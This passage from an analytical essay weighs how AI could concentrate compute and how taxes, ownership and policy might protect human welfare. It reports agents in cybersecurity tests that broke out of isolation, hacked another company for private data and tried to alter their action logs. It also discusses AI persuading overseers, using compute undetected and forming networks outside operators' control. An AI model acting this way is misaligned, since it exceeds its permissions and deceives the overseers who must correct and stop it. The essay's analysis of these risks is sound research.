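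This argument makes dominance by a bloc of countries much more plausible than dominance by one company. It is weakest on speed, because economies that double every year or two would leave rivals several years to copy technology, build their own chips or form alliances.

### Persuasion and unauthorised use

In all of these cases, people decide who gets the chips, and an AI system could also try to influence those people. Five companies own most of the compute, so an AI system would have to win over relatively few executives and officials. Kokotajlo's review describes a company that takes over the US government with the help of AI-enhanced lobbying and activism. He usually imagines that its own AI systems already control the company. Chan and colleagues warn that people with secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade key decision-makers.

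Persuasion by an AI system is more dangerous when it is gradual. If managers get used to approving whatever the system recommends, it could direct most of a company's compute while the legal owner stayed the same. Persuading an executive to make one purchase would not give the system control of a data centre, and directors, banks and regulators would all have to accept a large transfer.

An AI system might instead use computers without permission. In the most serious known case, in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were working on cybersecurity tests that were supposed to keep them apart. They communicated with one another, accessed the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get private information. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents also tried to alter records of their actions. Anthropic has investigated three real-world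 incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, and the UK AI Security Institute has reported unauthorised behaviour by agents during testing.

These incidents show that AI agents can exceed their instructions, cooperate and get into other organisations' computers without anyone asking them to, but not that they can acquire computing power at scale. The OpenAI agents were seeking information and ran on chips that OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI could still stop them. According to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI has since paused training of its most capable models.

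Half of the chips working at the end of 2025 would have equalled about 8 million H100s, or 27 times the capacity of Colossus 1. With servers and cooling, they would have needed around 12 gigawatts of power. If a system stole time on these chips, customers would notice any of their programs stopping, and operators would notice chips running at full power without a customer. Stolen time on scattered machines is also a poor substitute for a data centre, because large training runs need fast links between chips.

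However, a system could be dangerous with far less than half of the world's computing power. One per cent of the working chips is about 160,000 H100-equivalents, more than the roughly 103,000 that OpenAI used at the end of 2023. If a system could use that much without detection, it could run many copies of itself and perhaps continue its own research. Chan and colleagues worry that more capable systems could form persistent networks outside their operators' control. Unauthorised use could therefore much more plausibly let an AI system survive than let it gain most of the world's compute.

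### An AI system or its owner

When a company or government dominates through AI, the system does what its owner wants, so the danger comes from the owner's aims and from having no one left who can refuse. Chan and colleagues warn that automating key state functions reduces the number of people whose consent a ruler needs. When the AI system itself dominates, its owner may still legally own all the chips but no longer decides what runs on them.

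This second case might not show up at all in figures on ownership. Copies of Anthropic's models already run on chips that belong to Amazon, Google and SpaceX. If one model did most of the world's AI work, a fault in its goals would affect most of the compute in use, even if no owner had a majority. Different developers' systems might also cooperate. In the discussion below his review, Kokotajlo describes powerful AI systems forming a coalition against people.

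Physical shutdown is a better defence against a disobedient AI system than against a government that is using AI to dominate others. A data centre's operator can turn off its power and cooling. Chan and colleagues want governments to work with operators on ways to pause particular AI research workloads without cutting off hospitals and banks that use the same site. This could work well if the developer rents its chips and their owner recognises the danger in time. It is less reliable if the system has copies elsewhere or has persuaded the operator that nothing is wrong. A domineering government would not want to switch its AI off, so only people inside the country who still had access, or a foreign power willing to use force, could do so.

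Chan and colleagues point out that the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke conflict before anyone is dominant. A state that expects to fall permanently behind has a reason to sabotage the leader's data centres or threaten war, and controlling most of the world's compute would not automatically protect the leader from nuclear weapons. The risk of such a response could deter an attempt at dominance, but rivals could also start a war because they mistakenly believed someone was making one.

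The two kinds of majority create different risks. Rivals can watch for many months as a country buys chips and builds power stations, which gives them time to negotiate or match it. A software lead could become overwhelming within weeks without being visible from outside, so rivals would have to rely on spies, published claims and guesses. Chan and colleagues suggest that countries share information about incidents, report early warning signs and develop ways to verify any agreement to slow down. Without such measures, a frightened government might attack early, while the leader's chips are still concentrated at a few large sites.

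## Whether ownership, law and politics would protect human welfare

People could lose electricity and land to data centres even if no company or country ever controlled most of the world's computing power. The fifth disputed point is whether this would happen however much it harmed people. Data centres may be able to outbid households, but people own property, elect governments and can change the rules for how electricity and land are sold. They might lose these powers once AI can do their work for less than it costs them to live.

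### A small tax on a much larger output

People and their institutions now own or control nearly everything AI needs. A developer has to buy or lease land and get building permits and a grid connection. Cunningham and colleagues think politics and regulation could substantially slow the use of AI, even if AI became able to speed up its own development.

Companies also need customers, but this gives people only weak protection. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts consumer spending at about 70% of US output. However, a household without income is no longer a customer, and automated companies could sell to one another, as they do in Critch's story.

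Taxes could replace the lost income. Suppose output is $80,000 per person and labour receives 60% of it, so people earn an average of $48,000 from work. Suppose AI then takes over nearly all work, and labour's share falls to 1%. The table shows what tax on output would replace the lost wages if the government shared the revenue equally.

| Output compared with today | Average income from work | Tax needed to replace lost wages |
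|---|---|---|
| The same | $800 | 59% |
| 2 times | $1,600 | 29% |
| 5 times | $4,000 | 11% |
| 20 times | $16,000 | 2% |
| 100 times | $80,000 | None |

If output grew 20-fold, a 5% tax would fund a payment of $80,000 a year to everyone. A person who owned nothing would then have $96,000, twice as much as before, while the owners of capital would have 47 times as much, even if they paid the whole tax.

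The first two rows show the dangerous cases, in which wages collapse before output has grown much. The tax would also come on top of what governments already collect for schools, hospitals and other spending.

ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026) treats a sudden collapse as far-fetched. In its model, tax revenue would drop only if labour's share of income fell from 57% to 52% in a single year. Such a fall would be extraordinary, since labour's share in the United States has stayed near 60% for over a century. But this record offers little reassurance about a fast takeoff, which would itself be extraordinary.

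*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) estimates how productive AI must be to fund a payment to everyone worth 11% of output. If the public's share of AI's gains stays at its current level, AI has to be about 5.6 times as productive as existing automation. If that share is a third, 3.2 times is enough. For a payment worth 5% of output, the figures fall to 3.3 and 1.9, respectively. The share of gains that governments can collect therefore matters almost as much as AI's capabilities.

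For politics to protect human welfare, a government must be able to tax the new output, choose to share the proceeds with people who no longer produce much, and keep raising the payment as output grows. If output doubled every year while the payment rose by 10% a year, the payment would fall from 5% of output to about 0.25% in five years. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect owners of capital to lobby for this kind of lag. They also note that no country has yet permanently adopted a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions.

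Money alone would not protect access to land. If land keeps the same share of income, rents rise 20-fold along with output, so $96,000 would rent only a tenth as much land as $48,000 rents today. Someone would need $960,000 to rent as much as before, and providing that income would take a 59% tax. A law that reserved enough land for homes and farms could protect that access at a much lower cost.

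### Who would own the machines

People would depend less on tax-funded support if they all owned part of the automated economy, but ownership is very unequal. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, report that the wealthiest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares, while the poorer half own 1%. About half of that group's wealth is in property, mostly their own homes. A cheap house doesn't help produce chips, robots or energy, so its value might not rise with the new economy.

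In the 20-fold example, if ownership of all capital were distributed as shares are now, the poorer half would receive an average of about $32,000 a year from it. With $16,000 from work, they would have about as much as they earn today, even without a new tax. But 42% of Americans own no shares, and those with no other capital would have only the $16,000 from work.

Trammell and Patel argue that inequality would then keep growing. As long as machines need workers, an extra machine makes workers more valuable and other machines less so, which limits the gap between the owners of capital and everyone else. This limit disappears once machines no longer need workers. The rich also tend to save more and earn higher returns, partly because they can invest in private companies that are closed to small investors. Private companies held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.

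Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has it all. It is 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution, and the highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel think the coefficient could settle at around 0.95 after full automation even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns. They think it could rise further because saving rates and returns differ. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to combine imported machines with cheap labour.

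These are claims about relative income. Trammell and Patel say that wages could be very high in such a world, so their argument does not imply that people would go hungry. Extreme inequality would matter for welfare mainly because it affects who can outbid others for land and who can influence the government that sets taxes. Trammell and Patel propose a steeply progressive tax on capital, preferably worldwide, with especially heavy taxes on large inheritances.

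*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) calls an economy in which labour earns nothing a "knife-edge" case. It requires either machines that can replace people perfectly in everything, or capital that accumulates forever because its returns never fall below what savers demand. Otherwise, capital's share of income might rise to 60% or 70% and stop there. Rapid progress also makes machines obsolete sooner, and investors need compensation for that loss. Trammell and Patel cite a finding that the graphics chips used for AI lose 30% of their value each year. An investor who wants a 4% return would need such a chip to earn 34% of its price annually.

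This is a good reason not to treat a zero labour share as inevitable, but it does not rule out a very low one. The robot in Binder's example earns back its price in six weeks, far faster than investors would require. Its return would fall as the number of robots grew, and nobody knows where it would settle.

Albrecht's objection to the tax is stronger. If savers insist on a 4% return after tax and the government takes half of their return, they will fund only projects that earn at least 8%. Projects that earn between 4% and 8% never happen, so people who still work have fewer machines and earn lower wages. A heavy capital tax could therefore hurt workers if it came while they still depended on wages, though it would do them much less harm once they no longer did.

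Other critics think Trammell and Patel are too optimistic about human owners. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) compares people to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet industrialists overtook them within one or two centuries. The new wealth came from factories and railways, and landowners could not easily tell which would succeed. Similarly, people who own shares in today's companies may fail to invest in the new kinds of firm that grow fastest.

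Beren also argues that small losses of ownership accumulate. If 1% of new wealth goes to AI systems in each round of growth, the original owners' share falls by half after 69 rounds. He thinks established owners usually capture less than half of new wealth, in which case seven rounds would leave them with under 1%. He still expects most people to live much better than today, at least for decades, while they lose control of the economy.

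This calculation assumes that AI systems can accumulate property. A law could forbid that, and Beren wants people to prevent autonomous AI populations from emerging at all. Such a law would be harder to enforce if AI systems ran companies through human figureheads, a possibility that Growiec and colleagues mention. Ownership can protect people from competition, but not from an AI system strong enough to ignore the law. Growiec and colleagues add that tax policy becomes irrelevant if AI systems stop respecting property rights.

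### States that no longer need their citizens

Redistribution makes people's welfare depend on governments, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments will serve people less once they no longer need them. Competition for skilled workers encouraged states to provide schools, and the need for motivated soldiers encouraged them to extend political rights. Even under autocratic governments, police officers can refuse orders, and people can revolt as a last resort.

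AI could weaken all of these constraints at about the same time. A government could tax a few data centres instead of millions of workers, run its offices with software and use machines to watch for dissent. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to those of "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil. These governments need less from citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

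Redistribution through the tax in the earlier example could solve the economic problem but make the political one worse. People would go from paying taxes, which gives workers some leverage over the state, to living on state payments, which gives the state leverage over them.

Oil states are useful but mixed evidence. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has put much of the revenue into a public fund. This suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall if they exist beforehand. However, Norwegians still work, pay taxes and staff their own army, so the country has not faced the combination that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

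Trammell and Patel are more hopeful. They think redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments will no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work. They also suggest that political power may depend on the ability to destroy as well as to produce. Ordinary people might keep enough ability to destroy that they can demand a say, for example because AI makes biological weapons easier to create.

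In a reply below the essay, someone who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that a virus threatens people much more than a state that runs on machines. If citizens could cause such destruction, governments would also have a strong reason to restrict or reduce the population. The reply is convincing. Threats of mass killing would be a terrible foundation for democracy even if they worked, and constitutional limits on who commands automated forces seem much more promising.

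*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that scenarios in which people lose influence gradually assume that AI progress continues without interruption. But chip factories and power grids depend on stable societies, and mass unemployment could bring strikes, sabotage or a change of government long before machines could run everything themselves. Kulveit and colleagues are right that governments have a reason to serve citizens they depend on, but in a slow takeoff people would have years to act before that dependence ended. In a fast one, they might have very little time.

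### Electricity bills, memory and local opposition

The competition for resources has already begun on a small scale, and household electricity bills are the most direct place to look for it. AI still uses less than 1% of the world's electricity, but it can have a much larger effect on bills near a big data centre. Whether those bills rise or fall depends on who pays for the wires and power stations.

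Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so the utility must charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover those costs. A data centre then buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If serving it adds $100 million a year to the fixed costs, the charge falls to 9.2 cents for everyone, because the costs are spread over more kilowatt-hours. If serving it adds $400 million, the charge rises to 11.7 cents, and households help to pay for the data centre's supply.

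Fuel prices, storm damage and the replacement of old power lines can also raise household bills, so higher bills near data centres don't by themselves show that data centres caused them. Where data centres do raise bills, the cause is partly the market and partly the rules for sharing costs, which regulators can change.

Computer memory is a clearer case of the market overriding people's preferences. AI chips compete with phones and computers for memory from the same factories. If memory makes up 15% of the cost of making a phone, a doubling of memory prices raises that cost by 15%, and phone buyers have no vote on the increase.

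But the memory industry has always swung between gluts and shortages, so AI may not be the cause of every price rise. New factories should also ease a shortage within a few years. During a shortage, people pay more for a phone or delay an upgrade, which is much less serious than going short of food or heating.

Residents who persuade a council to refuse a data centre stop a sale that both buyer and seller want. However, a count of cancelled projects overstates residents' power, because developers also cancel when they cannot find money, customers or a grid connection, and some apply in several places when they intend to build in only one. A refusal may also just move the data centre to the next county, which protects the first town's land and water but does little to slow the growth of computing.

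A state can do more than a town. While the 2026 Texas pause on grid connections lasts, public authority constrains the market, because a developer cannot get a new connection just by offering more money. A pause can protect other customers or just give engineers time to work through a backlog of applications. Households gain lasting protection if, when connections resume, new data centres must pay for the equipment they need and shut down first in a shortage. If connections resume without such conditions, the pause will only have delayed the effects on households.

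These cases are too small to settle what would happen if AI used a third of the world's electricity. They show that people can still limit the resources data centres take. But today's residents, voters and regulators have the economic importance that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take away.

### Which policies could survive competition between states

Any protection that makes computing more expensive may drive it elsewhere. A policy is more robust if a country can adopt it alone without losing much, or if companies cannot avoid it by moving.

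Making data centres pay for their own power would give companies little reason to leave a country that could connect them quickly, even if their electricity cost twice as much. At $80 a megawatt-hour, running all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would cost about $21 billion a year, roughly 2% of what the industry is about to spend annually on chips and data centres. But because power is such a small share of their spending, these companies could still outbid households for gas and turbines, even if they paid every bill in full and built their own power stations.

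Taxes on computing are more vulnerable. Michel's *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* lists former presidential candidate Andrew Yang and economist Simon Johnson among the supporters of such a tax, which Johnson favours as a way to slow automation. Michel rejects the premise that AI is shifting income from labour to capital. ITIF objects that taxing compute or AI use would make productive technology more expensive and so weaken national competitiveness.

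Fast growth would make this problem worse. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its taxes. If the investor earns 5% a year and puts all new investment in the second country, that country will have twice as much of the capital as the first after about a decade. With a 100% return, this takes a year. Chips that lose 30% of their value a year speed up the shift, because their owner can replace them somewhere else.

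A country can tax AI services where they are used instead of taxing the servers that run them. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a tax on the value of AI services used in a country. The tax still raises about 3.7% of output as the share of computing located in the country falls from 100% to 20%, whereas a tax on servers would lose revenue. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, also favour taxing AI services when people consume them, as a sales tax does, because a tax on compute discourages investment.

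This works only while people do most of the consuming. Growiec and colleagues expect chips and robots to become scarcer than software once AI can do everything, so nearly all income would go to the owners of hardware. A tax on AI software's output would then raise very little revenue.

Korinek and Lockwood consider a more extreme economy, in which AI systems own most of the capital and use it for their own purposes. Taxing that capital more heavily gives people more now but leaves less to grow, just as a forester who cuts more timber this year leaves less to grow for later. In their simplest model, the best annual tax on AI-owned capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%. With a different assumption about how people trade present against future consumption, and a 20% return on capital, the best tax is about 11%.

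Such a tax would put a country at a disadvantage against rivals that did not impose it. If two countries start out equal and only one imposes the 4% tax, the untaxed economy is 2.3 times the size of the taxed one after 20 years. With an 11% tax, it is ten times the size. The taxed country could still give its people a good life, but only if the larger country left it alone.

Tax havens are also easier to discipline today than they might be after a fast takeoff. Trammell and Patel recall that in 2010 the United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America. That worked because Switzerland's economy was small, but a haven full of robots could outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it.

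Land taxes avoid this problem because owners cannot move land abroad. Trammell and Patel put the share of world income that goes to natural resources at about 5%, so taxing that income could not do much to limit inequality. But in the earlier example, paying everyone $80,000 took only 5% of output. In practice, taking all of the income from land would make it worthless to its owners, and a government would have to value the land separately from the buildings on it.

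Broad ownership may be the best protection against uncertainty about AI's economic effects. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that governments buy shares in AI companies through public funds, or give every citizen a stake, an idea known as universal basic capital. If AI falls short of expectations, the shares earn a modest return, and if it transforms the economy, they pay out just as wages and taxes on wages disappear. The payments also rise automatically as capital grows, without a new political fight each year. Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell their stakes, or the shares would soon end up with the rich again.

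A fund can own shares in foreign companies, so even a country without an AI industry could take part. Buying five per cent of the world's productive capital, which Forethought estimates at $400 trillion, would cost $20 trillion. This is large but not impossible, at less than a fifth of one year's world output. The main risks are that the fund misses the companies that matter most, as Beren warns, or that a foreign government confiscates its shares. Windfall clauses, which are voluntary promises by AI companies to share exceptional profits, are weaker because they bind only the companies that make them.

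Reserving resources protects welfare most directly. A country that guarantees its people land, water and a minimum supply of electricity loses some computing to its neighbours, but the relative loss shrinks as supply grows. If the world's electricity generation grew 16-fold, setting aside as much as everyone uses today would take only about 6% of it. The loss is greatest early on, before new power stations are ready.

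An international agreement to slow AI development would address this timing problem. AI's demand for power is growing much faster than a country could increase its electricity supply, even with an all-out expansion. Slower growth in demand would give power stations, tax systems and public funds time to catch up.

Competition threatens a slowdown more than any other policy, because each country gains by continuing while the others wait. Chan and colleagues suggest ways to verify an agreement to slow down, as well as a limit on how fast AI capabilities may grow. Inspectors could count large data centres much more easily than detect a better algorithm, so a limit on new data centres could protect household electricity more reliably than it could prevent a software explosion.
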